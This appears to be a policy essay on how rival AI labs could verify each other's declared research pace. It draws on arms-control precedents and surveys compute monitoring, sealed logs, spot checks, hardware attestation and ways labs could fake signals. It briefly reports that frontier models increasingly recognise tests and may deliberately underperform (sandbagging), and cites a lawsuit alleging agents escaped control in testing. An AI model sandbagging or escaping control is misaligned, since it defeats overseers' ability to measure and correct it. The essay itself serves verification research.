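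Checking past AI research would also be harder. No government can change the rate at which plutonium-241 decays, so inspectors in 1992 could date work that North Korea had not declared. A chip used for experiments last spring looks no different from one used to serve customers. The remaining evidence is mostly files, such as job logs, code histories and the models themselves, and the lab can delete or rewrite the ones it controls.

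If evaluators arrived only after a rival became suspicious, they might face the same problem as the inspectors beside North Korea's storage pond. The models might still be there, but nobody could prove when the lab trained them or which experiments led to them. To avoid this, labs would have to start keeping tamper-evident computing records before anyone had a reason to falsify them.

Evaluators would also need more freedom than the visitors to Dimona had. A lab with weeks of notice could stage what it shows them, so evaluators should be able to choose which weeks of records to examine and which researchers to interview, without telling the lab their choices until they arrive.

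## Can a declaration be checked without entering the laboratory?

Evaluators who can read any record and question any researcher will learn a lab's methods as well as its pace, which gives the lab a reason to keep them out. The nuclear powers had the same problem with their missiles and warheads. They found ways to check some declarations from a distance, and physicists have since tested ways to check others at close range without revealing a weapon's design. Most equivalent methods for AI check how a lab uses its chips, and few are ready.

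### Agreeing to be watched

The first agreements limiting long-range missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, did not provide for inspectors. Each country would monitor the other with its own national technical means, mainly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's or impede them by deliberate concealment. Later treaties required each side to make satellite monitoring easier. Under START, signed in 1991, a country that cut up a bomber had to leave the pieces in the open for 90 days.

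New START, in force from 2011, gave analysts a list to compare with satellite images. Twice a year, the United States and Russia exchanged databases of their missiles, launchers and bombers, including where they were based. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier. Each government had to notify the other when it moved or scrapped one, and they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. The list made cheating riskier, because a single unlisted missile was evidence of a violation even if the total was under the limit.

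New START's inspections and data exchange stopped before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States withheld its own in response. American satellites can still photograph Russian bases, but an analyst who spots a missile no longer has a current list to check it against, and the treaty no longer obliges Russia to leave it in view.

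AI developers or their governments could promise not to put data centres underground, disguise cooling equipment, run useless computations to mask a change in power use, or buy chips through front companies. Making these promises would not reveal any research methods. A lab that then did any of these things would attract suspicion, whereas today it could explain it as ordinary commercial secrecy.

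### Proving that a warhead is real

New START's inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. A treaty to dismantle warheads would need more than a count, because a country could hand over dummies. Measuring a warhead's radiation can show whether it is real. In July 1989 American scientists put a detector on a missile launch tube aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* and identified uranium-235 and plutonium inside. But a detailed enough measurement also reveals how the warhead is built.

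In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around this, based on zero-knowledge proofs from cryptography. Suppose a host wants to show that two closed cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing that the number is 37. The host secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets, and the inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket. Both buckets then hold 100 marbles.

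If the second cup held only 30 marbles, the host could put 70 in its bucket to bring the total to 100. But half the time the inspector would pair the cups and buckets the other way, and the totals would be 107 and 93. A cheating host would get through five rounds only once in 32 attempts.

In the real system, neutrons replace the marbles. The host loads detectors with secret counts, and a neutron beam passing through the warhead adds to them. A genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, so the inspector sees a pattern only if the warhead is fake.

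Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested this method in 2016 on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and the detectors showed when two arrangements differed. In 2018 Jayson Vavrek and colleagues used gamma rays to distinguish objects containing uranium from fakes that contained lead instead. Neither team used a real warhead. The method proves only that two objects match, so the inspector needs a reference object known to be genuine, perhaps from a missile chosen at random in the field. A check that compares an AI lab's work with a reference would also depend on where the reference came from.

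### Power, heat and chip sales

A frontier data centre is hard to hide from satellites. Its substations and rows of cooling fans show up in ordinary images, and infrared sensors can show whether it is running. Nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, so analysts can estimate its maximum power from its cooling equipment. Private researchers already do this with commercial satellite images and planning documents.

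A site's power gives only a rough idea of how much computing it can do. An Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, needs about 1.5 kilowatts, so a 150-megawatt site could run 100,000 of them. If the owner installed newer chips that each need 2 kilowatts but work 2.5 times as fast, the site would hold 75,000 and do nearly twice as much computing with the same power, and a satellite might not detect the change.

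A meter inside the building could show more about what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. Meta's engineers reported that this made power use swing by tens of megawatts while they were training Llama 3. Power use from serving customers tends to follow the time of day. IFP describes metering devices that would use these patterns to classify the work without letting sensitive data leave the site.

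Reinforcement learning would be harder to classify, because a model in training spends much of its time generating answers, just as it does for customers. A lab can also run dummy calculations to smooth its power use, and may have a good reason to, since sudden swings are bad for the grid. Measuring a site's power is a mature technique, but using that measurement to infer what work the site is doing is not, at least when the operator is trying to disguise it.

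Sales records give a second estimate of how many chips a lab has. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, and they know how many they have shipped to each buyer. If a lab declares 100,000 chips and its suppliers' records show 130,000, it has to explain the other 30,000. It may have resold them or kept them as spares, or it may be running them somewhere it hasn't declared.

The chip records are scattered among manufacturers, server builders and cloud companies that have no duty to show them to a rival. They don't show where chips are after smugglers or resellers have moved them, or what anyone uses a chip for. IFP wants the US Commerce Department to track sales of American chips. That would help the US government more than it would help a Chinese lab trying to check an American one, and it would not cover chips that China makes for itself.

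### Sealed logs and random checks

Evaluators who arrived after the event would need tamper-evident records, which are technically simple. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint, and changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely. A lab could log every job its chips run and send the log's fingerprint to a rival each night. The rival would learn nothing about the jobs. But if the lab later showed the log to an evaluator, the evaluator could recalculate the fingerprint and see whether anyone had altered the log since that night.

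Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to catch false security certificates. For AI, the labs would have to agree on what counts as a job and how to describe one. They would also need to stop their own staff from writing false entries, because a false entry looks the same as a true one once it is sealed. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The lab would then have to produce a training record that leads to that exact model.

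Spot checks can test whether the entries are true. An evaluator picks logged jobs at random, and a computer that both sides trust runs them again. If the lab logged an experiment as work for a customer, the second run should not reproduce the recorded output. Suppose 2% of the logged jobs are false. Each check then has a 98% chance of finding nothing wrong, and the chance that 200 checks all find nothing is 0.98 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 1.8%. The evaluator therefore has a 98% chance of catching at least one false job. In general, if a share *f* of the jobs is false and the evaluator checks *n* of them,

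chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

As long as the log is much larger than the sample, its size hardly affects the chance of finding a false job, so 200 checks are about as good for a million jobs as for twenty thousand. The chance depends much more on the share of jobs that are false. If that share is 0.2%, 200 checks have only a 33% chance of finding one, and the evaluator needs about 2,000 checks to raise the chance to 98%.

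A lab that wanted to hide work would put it in a few large jobs. Suppose a lab logs 10,000 jobs, and the only falsely logged one uses a tenth of all the computing. An evaluator who picks 200 jobs at random has a 2% chance of including it. An evaluator who instead picks 200 chip-hours at random and checks the job running in each is almost certain to include it. The agreement should therefore specify the sampling rule and a method of random selection that neither side can influence.

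Re-running a job is not always conclusive either. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, so the evaluator has to allow some mismatch, and a lab could design a false job to stay within that limit. If a re-run exposes a false job only half the time, the 98% chance of detection in the first example falls to 87%. The trusted computer would also have to run the lab's code without revealing it to anyone. IFP lists spot checks among the promising methods, but doesn't consider any of the methods mature.

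Even perfect re-runs cannot reveal computers that the lab left out of the log. If a lab has 100,000 chips, logs 80,000 of them honestly and runs secret experiments on the rest, every check will pass, whether the evaluator makes 200 or 20,000. The 98% chance of catching a lie applies only to lies in the log, and this log contains none. The American visitors to Dimona had the same problem with Israel's undeclared uranium.

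The log is therefore only as reliable as the chip count behind it. A lab could rent plenty of chips elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced groups (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. It expects that the top labs may hold a much larger share within a few years. That would leave fewer places to hide an undeclared project, but also make each lab's own log more important.

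### Traffic between machines

Chips training one model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one set of adjustments is about 2 terabytes, and a standard training run shares a new set at every step, whereas a thousand-word answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes. A device on the cables between groups of machines could therefore detect a large training run by counting bytes, without reading them. It could also enforce a limit by slowing the connection enough to stop the groups from training one model together, while still letting them serve customers.

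In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that needs much less traffic because groups of chips work separately for long stretches before combining their results. In the team's tests on small models, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. That would reduce the average traffic in the example above from 2 terabytes a step to 4 gigabytes. Traffic counts would also miss small experiments, which can run on a single server without using the monitored cables. Network equipment has counted bytes for decades, but using the counts to check an uncooperative lab remains a research problem.

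### Proofs from mathematics and hardware

The computing equivalent of the warhead test is a zero-knowledge proof that a lab ran a particular calculation correctly. The lab publishes a fingerprint of its model, runs the calculation and produces a short mathematical proof, which anyone can check without seeing the model or the data. In principle, a lab could prove its loss on a shared test this way.

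The obstacle is the extra computing that cryptographic proofs require. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A modern chip completes the pass itself in well under a second. Training involves a vast number of passes through much larger models. Making these proofs faster is one of the problems for which IFP would offer a prize.

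Hardware could do the same job with far less computing. A chip can use a secret key installed at the factory to sign a statement about the program it is running, and Nvidia already sells chips with a feature of this kind. But the feature was designed mainly to protect customers who rent chips. In a dispute between labs, the lab being checked owns the machines and can take them apart. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted the signing keys of Intel and AMD processors. They could then also fake the evidence that Nvidia's feature depends on. IFP wants more secure versions, but a lab would still have to replace or refit the chips it already has.

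IFP also describes an AI inspector, a model that both sides trust. It would read a lab's confidential files, give a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then have its memory wiped. This is the only method here that could examine research notes as well as computing. But two rivals would have to agree on a model that neither had tampered with, and the lab could plant misleading documents. The designers of warhead tests avoided a similar problem by keeping the secret out of the measuring device.

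### What counting chips leaves out

If all of this worked, a rival could learn how many chips a lab has and roughly how it divides them between uses. If a lab has 216 million chip-hours in a quarter and can prove that 60% of them served customers, its research used at most about 86 million. This ceiling is useful because experiments need chips. But research pace also depends on how much the lab learns from each chip-hour, which can change even when the number of chips and their allocation stay the same.

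Training compute can be a poor guide to a model's ability. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some of those models had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, who posted the figure on X, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. He also thought that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms. Anthropic did not publish how much each improvement had contributed.

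An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 chips 29 days, or 25,000 chips about four months. A site with 25,000 chips would draw less than 40 megawatts, which is modest for an AI data centre. Anthropic has proposed lowering the legal threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations, which the same site could do in 12 days. A rival trying to verify an agreement with that lower limit would have to look for much shorter runs or much smaller sites.

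The disclosure alarmed some supporters of international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) noted that McCandlish had confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning. A proposal called Plan A would require developers to publish improvements in training methods, assuming that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a dangerous model needs less computing than the planners assumed, an unmonitored cluster may be big enough to train one. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the planners had assumed, and that a pause could not last as long.

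Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had written "most", so the strongest models could have used more. In his hypothetical, Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the methods available later in 2026 were three times as efficient. Reproducing Fable 5.0 would then still take 10²⁶ operations, and a better model would take more. On these figures, counting chips would still constrain a secret project, but only a third as much as before. His figures are guesses, and Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the number of operations each model took.

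Other evidence also points to efficiency. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argued that algorithms had improved so fast in recent years that pretraining loss now reflects a model's ability far better than total training compute does. In November, Don't Worry About the Vase quoted a METR employee who preferred loss to compute as a measure for pacing, because gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss is more ambiguous because, if gw is right, it came partly from larger training runs, which a chip count might have detected.

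Better data can raise efficiency as much as better model designs do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public datasets and published training methods of 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, while newer model designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 could do in about seven hours, so the ratio may differ for frontier models. But a lab that filters its text better will get a better model from the same chips, and measuring its power use will not reveal the improvement.

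Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much computing it takes to find such improvements, using 36 pretraining innovations from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap of eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server, would still have allowed about half of them. Among innovations that used significant resources, however, the computing required doubled each year. A lab that could experiment only on hidden servers would miss some of the ideas that need the most computing, but it could still make a good deal of progress unnoticed.

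Verified computing could still help outsiders measure progress in a lab's methods indirectly. Suppose a lab proves that it trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders find that the model performs as well as last year's, which took 3 × 10²⁶. They can then tell that the lab's methods have become three times as efficient without seeing those methods. This works only after the lab has trained a model and let someone test it, so a rival learns how productive the last round of research was, but not whether an experiment last week found something better.

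### A consortium and a test data centre

IFP estimates that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification, and that most of the promising methods have never become working prototypes. Its August 2026 plan would create an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium would decide what labs and governments need to be able to verify and by when, then pay teams to build it. Philanthropists could run it alone, but IFP thinks that the leading labs may not cooperate closely without the government, and that only the government can say which checks a treaty would need.

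Some of the money would go on prizes. A simple prize would reward whoever solved a well-defined problem, such as working out what kind of job a data centre is running from its power readings. A larger contest would give each team a small computing cluster (under a megawatt) and have the teams sign mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. This would test the methods against people trying to defeat them, which laboratory demonstrations usually don't do.

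The consortium would then coordinate a pilot data centre in which the separate methods work together on frontier models at a reasonable cost. IFP expects this to take a series of pilots, in which intelligence agencies and other skilled attackers look for ways to cheat. Even a successful pilot would show only that one cooperative site could be made verifiable. Labs would still have to install the equipment in data centres they designed for speed, and accept any loss of performance.

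The prices in the plan are for test hardware. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. Equipping a real lab would cost more. A lab with 100,000 chips, at 72 to a rack, would have almost 1,400 racks worth over $4 billion, so verification equipment that added 1% to the price would cost more than $40 million. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, and the loss of computing speed could easily matter more.

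Time may be the tighter limit. IFP sets no completion date for the data centre, while OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. IFP warns that governments that wanted a reliable international agreement today would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, and that without better methods, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

In the meantime, intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking. IFP recommends that American agencies track where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips and how they use them, using satellites, intercepted communications, human sources and supply-chain records. Some of these methods are much more intrusive than watching from a distance, and a rival government might respond by hiding more. A company can buy satellite pictures of its competitor's data centres, but for the rest it would depend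 on what its own government was willing to share.

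## Which signals could be faked cheaply?

Power readings and chip counts show how large Lab B's research effort could be. To judge how fast that research is moving, Lab A still depends mostly on B's own figures. B may well be honest, but A has to consider how B could distort each figure if it wanted to look slow.

A can put four questions to any signal:

- How much would it cost B to fake?
- How likely is A to find out, and how soon?
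- Can an honest lab send it at a bearable cost?
- How closely does it follow research pace?

The cost of faking and the chance of exposure work together. Faking pays if

value of looking slow > cost of faking + chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose that looking slow is worth $400 million to B, that the fake costs $10 million, and that exposure would cost $1 billion in lawsuits and lost trust. B can expect to gain by cheating unless the chance of exposure is above 39%. If B expects to be far ahead within a year, and half of all exposures would come too late to hurt it, the overall chance of exposure must be above 78% to deter it.

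The other two questions rule out signals that are hard to fake but useless. If a signal is too burdensome even for honest labs to send, A learns nothing when B doesn't send it. B couldn't hide the number of buildings on its campus for long, but A can't infer B's pace from that number.

### Four ways to mislead a rival

A developer can simply lie in its declaration. North Korea did so in 1992, when it declared one round of plutonium separation but the inspectors' samples pointed to three. Lying is easy, but anyone who knows the truth can expose it, and in an AI lab that could be hundreds of people.

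B can also choose a convenient definition. In September 2026 news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, but the next month Axios reported that it was $20 billion less. Sources said the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use OpenAI's models and the cloud company keeps some of it, OpenAI could count the whole $100 or only its own share. The wider definition made revenue look 40% higher with no extra sales. Research pace doesn't even have the accounting standards and auditors that revenue has.

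Another way to fake a signal is to show something true but unrepresentative. From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The car ran its pollution controls fully during the test, so the laboratory readings were accurate, but on the road it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, about seven years after the first sales. The software was cheap to make, although the affair has since cost the company more than $30 billion. A rival AI lab would need to discover a similar deception much sooner than seven years.

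Finally, B can move the activity elsewhere. Shortly before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, it was moving about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet for a few days around the end of each quarter. It booked short-term loans as sales and so reported less debt than it usually had, as a court-appointed examiner publicly explained in 2010. A lab that had to report its compute split as of the last day of each quarter could do much the same by running that week's experiments on rented chips. Reporting an average for the whole quarter would prevent this, but not a permanent move to chips that B leaves out of its report.

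An outright lie is the easiest way of faking a declaration to prove afterwards. If a developer instead chooses a convenient definition of what it reports, the employees who compile the figures may all be telling the truth and may not realise that the result misleads anyone.

### Code, surveys and headcount

A lab can manipulate the share of code that AI writes with almost no effort. Anthropic put its share at more than 80% in June 2026, while Chan and colleagues cite 50% of new code for Google, but the two companies may not be counting the same thing. If AI drafts 80 of every 100 lines and a programmer rewrites 30 of those, the lab could report 80% by counting drafts or 50% by counting finished code. Outsiders can't inspect the code to see which method the lab used. Honest labs can easily publish the figure because it reveals so little, and it is only loosely related to pace.

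B can skew a staff survey without altering the answers, by asking about all of a researcher's work when it wants a low figure and only about coding when it wants a high one. Staff can also be honestly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers estimated that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that outsiders write the survey that lab leaders give their engineers. B would then no longer control the wording, but employees who own shares in B would still have a financial interest in the answers.

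Headcount is harder to falsify because researchers have public profiles, publish papers and change employers. Chan and colleagues consider it one of the two most feasible metrics for third parties to estimate from public sources. B could still move researchers to a contractor or give them product job titles. But this would take some effort, and headcount is a weak signal because a lab may hire more people while it automates.

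### The compute split

A developer can change its declared split between capabilities and safety compute by relabelling jobs. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) looked for a definition that would hold up against this. They were writing about limits on the compute that companies use to improve AI, but a declaration needs the same definition. The simplest robust definition counts everything a company does as capabilities work. Companies then have no labels to manipulate, but they also get no credit for moving chips to safety research.

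Westover and Sheffield therefore propose a narrower definition with exemptions, including ones for some safety work and product development. They would drop either of those exemptions if it proved too hard to judge. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

Suppose B uses half its computing for customers, 30% for capabilities research, 10% for safety and 10% for products. If the declaration counts only capabilities research, B can lower its declared share from 30% to 20% by relabeling a third of that research as product development. If the declaration counts everything except service to customers, the same relabeling leaves the share at 50%.

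Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little computing as negligible. That is reasonable for a limit on compute but riskier for a declaration of pace, because many useful training ideas have come from small experiments. Whichever definition B uses, A can't check the labels without something like the sealed logs and spot checks described earlier.

### Benchmark scores

AI companies have a record of inflating their benchmark scores. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had tuned this version to please voters, and it ranked second. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the Llama 4 release.

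Choosing the best of many attempts raises a score even if none of the attempts is really better than the others. If the scores of 27 equally good variants vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above their true level.

A lab that wants to look slow needs a low score, which is easier to get than a high one. Chan and colleagues point out that results depend on the set-up and on the software around the model, so B can lower its score by allowing its model fewer attempts or less time. B can also choose which benchmark to report. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures but not on a fourth, the machine-learning puzzles. B could accurately quote the puzzle result and leave out the other three. Epoch suggested that companies had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tests with such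 tight limits on attempts and tools, and noted that it had little data from before reasoning models.

Developers could also fake test results, as Volkswagen did with cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. A model can deliberately perform badly when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Chan and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

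Outsiders can repeat most tests on a released model within days, which is how they discovered Meta's special version. They can't do this for internal models, which are the ones A worries about.

### Pretraining loss

A lab can deliberately make its model's loss worse, even though loss looks more objective than a benchmark. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Jared Kaplan's objection that a lab could change its training to worsen the loss without weakening the model, and so evade a limit with almost no sacrifice.

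Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A milder version would look less absurd. Suppose one token in 200 contains a rare symbol, and the model gives those tokens a probability of one in a million when it would normally give them 50%. The loss on each rises from 0.7 to 13.8, which adds 0.066 to the average. OpenAI's latest internal model would then score about 0.80 instead of 0.73, which would hide about five months of progress at the 2026 rate. An auditor who looked at the errors token by token would spot this quickly, because a few tokens would account for the entire increase.

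Other changes are harder to judge because a lab might have good reasons for them:

- A new tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, changes the loss per token.
- Some training data may worsen the loss in ways that later training can't easily undo.
- A model trained to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, is no longer learning quite the task that the loss measures.

Even an honest lab can mislead people this way. If the concern noted in Don't Worry About the Vase is right, OpenAI's curve makes no correction for the tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. That tokeniser has about twice as many possible tokens as the old one, so it tends to split a text into fewer pieces, which raises the loss per piece. The curve would then understate OpenAI's progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look sharper than it was.

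Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read a lab's training code and datasets. The auditors could also train the model a little further to reveal any ability the lab had hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice gross manipulation, after which the standard could be tightened. They concede that it may be unclear what counts as manipulation, but still think loss is harder to game than a lab's own written case that its model is safe. Kaplan also thinks scrutiny by regulators might deter gaming, according to The Rupture Brief.

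A common test set would address the problems with both tokenisers and private code, and Ivanov has shown that using one is practical. He tested 19 open-weight reasoning models on nine datasets of code, web text and other material, and adjusted the results for differences in tokenisers. All the text was newer than the models' training data, so they could not have memorised it. His main result was nearly the same for code as for ordinary text. But Ivanov could download the models, and he did not examine whether a lab could make its loss artificially high.

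### Releases, pauses and power

B can't lie about when it releases a model publicly, but it can make its progress look slower by delaying the release. Suppose B's internal models gain 12 points a year on some index and reach customers two months after training. If B stretches that delay to five months over the next year, customers see a gain of only nine points, and B looks 25% slower than it is. To keep up the appearance, B must keep lengthening the delay and losing sales to competitors, so the deception gets more expensive the longer it lasts.

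Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can look like faster progress even when nothing else has changed. It checked for this by drawing a line between successive record-setting models.

Announced pauses are a poor signal because an honest lab gives up weeks of work, while a dishonest one needs only a press release. A lawsuit might still expose a false announcement. The Rupture Brief reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. The case is not about the pause that OpenAI says it made in September, but litigation can force a company to hand over internal records. Those records could show what OpenAI's models were doing that month, though a rival might wait years for them.

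Energy use is the hardest figure to fake at a known site, because someone else supplies the electricity and satellites can see the cooling equipment. A developer could most easily get around this by moving work to a site its rival isn't watching. But energy use is a poor guide to the pace of research, since better methods can produce the same model with less energy.

### Letting rivals and evaluators in

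A could learn more by using B's internal models itself. OpenAI and Anthropic set a partial precedent in the summer of 2025, when they tested each other's models for misbehaviour, though all the models were already public. To support a declaration of pace, B would have to offer its strongest internal model, but it could offer its second strongest instead. A has never seen the strongest model, so it would not notice the substitution until B released it. Access is also risky for an honest B, because A could train its own models on the answers.

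Evaluators with access to records are much harder to fool. B would have to falsify job logs, code histories and internal messages, and its staff would have to tell the same false story in interviews. Hosts can still deceive visitors whose movements they control, as happened at Dimona. An evaluator who needs B's invitation for the next visit may also hesitate to publish a harsh finding.

How much an honest lab gives up by providing evidence depends on who sees it. METR could use Anthropic's internal data while the published report left much of it out. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, suspected that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's loss figures before the company published any, though he had no inside information. If he was right, an evaluator could assess those figures while competitors saw only the conclusion.

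### The signals compared

In the table, E marks a rating that rests mainly on documented evidence, and J marks a judgement.

| Signal | Cost of faking | Chance and speed of discovery | Cost to an honest lab | Link to research pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Very low (J) | Low (J) | Low (E) | Weak (J) |
| Staff surveys | Very low (J) | Low (J) | Low (E) | Weak (E) |
| Headcount | Moderate (J) | Fairly high, within months (J) | Low to moderate (J) | Weak (J) |
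| Compute split | Low without sealed logs (J) | Low without sealed logs (J) | High (J) | Moderate (J) |
| Benchmark scores | Low (E) | High for public models, within days or weeks; low for internal ones (E) | Low (E) | Moderate (E) |
| Pretraining loss | Very low on a private test (J) | Low without auditors (J) | Moderate (E) | Moderate (E) |
| Release dates | Low at first, then rising (J) | High, but only at the next big release (J) | Low (E) | Weak (E) |
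| Announced pauses | Very low (J) | Low (J) | High (J) | Weak (J) |
| Energy use | High at a known site (J) | High at a known site (E) | Low (J) | Weak (E) |
| Rival access to internal models | Moderate (J) | Low until release (J) | High (J) | Moderate (J) |
| Evaluators with access to records | High (J) | Fairly high, within months (J) | Moderate to high (E) | Strong, but imprecise (E) |

In the column on how hard each signal is to fake, only the rating for benchmarks is based on evidence. There is no documented case of a lab falsifying a declaration of its research pace, but this offers little reassurance because such declarations are new and outsiders have checked few of them.

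Most figures that an honest lab can easily publish are also easy to fake. Energy use is the main exception, but it is weak evidence of pace. Giving evaluators access to a lab's records best combines resistance to faking with information about pace, but it burdens an honest lab much more than publishing a benchmark score does.

### Several signals at once

Chan and colleagues recommend using metrics in combination, because each can make up for the weaknesses of others. A combination is also harder to fake. If developer A has a 30% chance of catching a fake in any one signal, and developer B has to fake five independent signals, A has an 83% chance of catching at least one.

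The figures must also be consistent with each other. Suppose B has 216 million chip-hours a quarter and declares that research has fallen from 60% of its computing to 40%. B would have moved about 43 million chip-hours to its customers, raising their share from 40% to 60%. A can then look for signs of this, such as higher revenue, heavier traffic or faster service. If A finds none, B may have an innocent explanation, such as serving customers with larger models, but B will have to give it and A can check it too.

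This advantage mostly disappears if B controls all the sources. One office can adjust five figures until they agree, and A's chance of catching the fake may be little better than 30%. Volkswagen's cars would have passed a hundred more laboratory tests, because the same software would have detected each one, but they gave different results on ordinary roads. More forms would not have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme either, because the same government would have filled them in. A should therefore care more about who produces the signals than about how many there are. If they came from an electricity supplier, a chip manufacturer and an outside evaluator, a fake would survive only if all three were wrong or conspired.

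Adding signals also produces more false alarms. If each of five quarterly figures has a 5% chance of looking suspicious by accident, an honest lab has a 23% chance of raising at least one alarm in a quarter and 64% over a year. Without an agreed way to ask about discrepancies, many signals could make A more nervous than a few would.

### Labs that exaggerate

B may also want to look faster than it is, because fast progress attracts investors, customers and recruits. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong test results for marketing and leave out weak ones. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. He had raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, the automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand.

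People usually believe an admission that goes against the speaker's interest. If only rivals were listening, few slow labs would claim to have doubled their pace. Suppose 80 of every 100 fast labs would make that claim, and 10 of every 100 slow ones. A rival that had thought a lab equally likely to be fast or slow should, on hearing the claim, raise its estimate that the lab is fast to 89%. If investors are listening too, and 50 of every 100 slow labs would make the claim, the estimate should rise only to 62%.

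Modest statements are ambiguous because their credibility depends on whom the speaker wants to influence. In December 2026, Jakub Pachocki said that models help researchers turn ideas into working results but do not yet drive a research programme. An executive trying to impress investors would be unlikely to say this, which makes it more believable, but one trying to calm a competitor might.

Exaggeration can do as much damage as concealment. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many Americans believed their country had fallen behind, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In 1961 US intelligence concluded, largely from satellite pictures, that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but by then the United States was building far more.

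If a lab had to give investors and rivals the same figure for its pace of research, overstating it would alarm the rivals and understating it would disappoint the investors. These pressures need not balance, however. Shortly before a share sale, a lab has more reason than usual to appear fast, so rivals should discount its claims of speed.

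## Can more openness make the race worse?

Even if Lab B's figures are accurate and Lab A believes them, sharing them could speed up the race. A might learn that it is behind and cut its safety testing, or pick up enough about B's methods to catch up. Learning that B has stopped could even encourage A to carry on alone for a while.

### When to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a dangerous technology at the same speed. Each firm chooses only when to stop, and it cannot restart. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how advanced the leader's technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

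A firm whose rival has stopped beside it should continue as long as

proportional gain in profit from advancing > disaster rate

Suppose another year of work would permanently raise A's profits by 8%. If the year carries a 5% risk of disaster, A's expected future profits are multiplied by about 1.08 × 0.95 = 1.026, so A continues. If the risk has grown to 10%, the multiplier is 0.972, so A stops.

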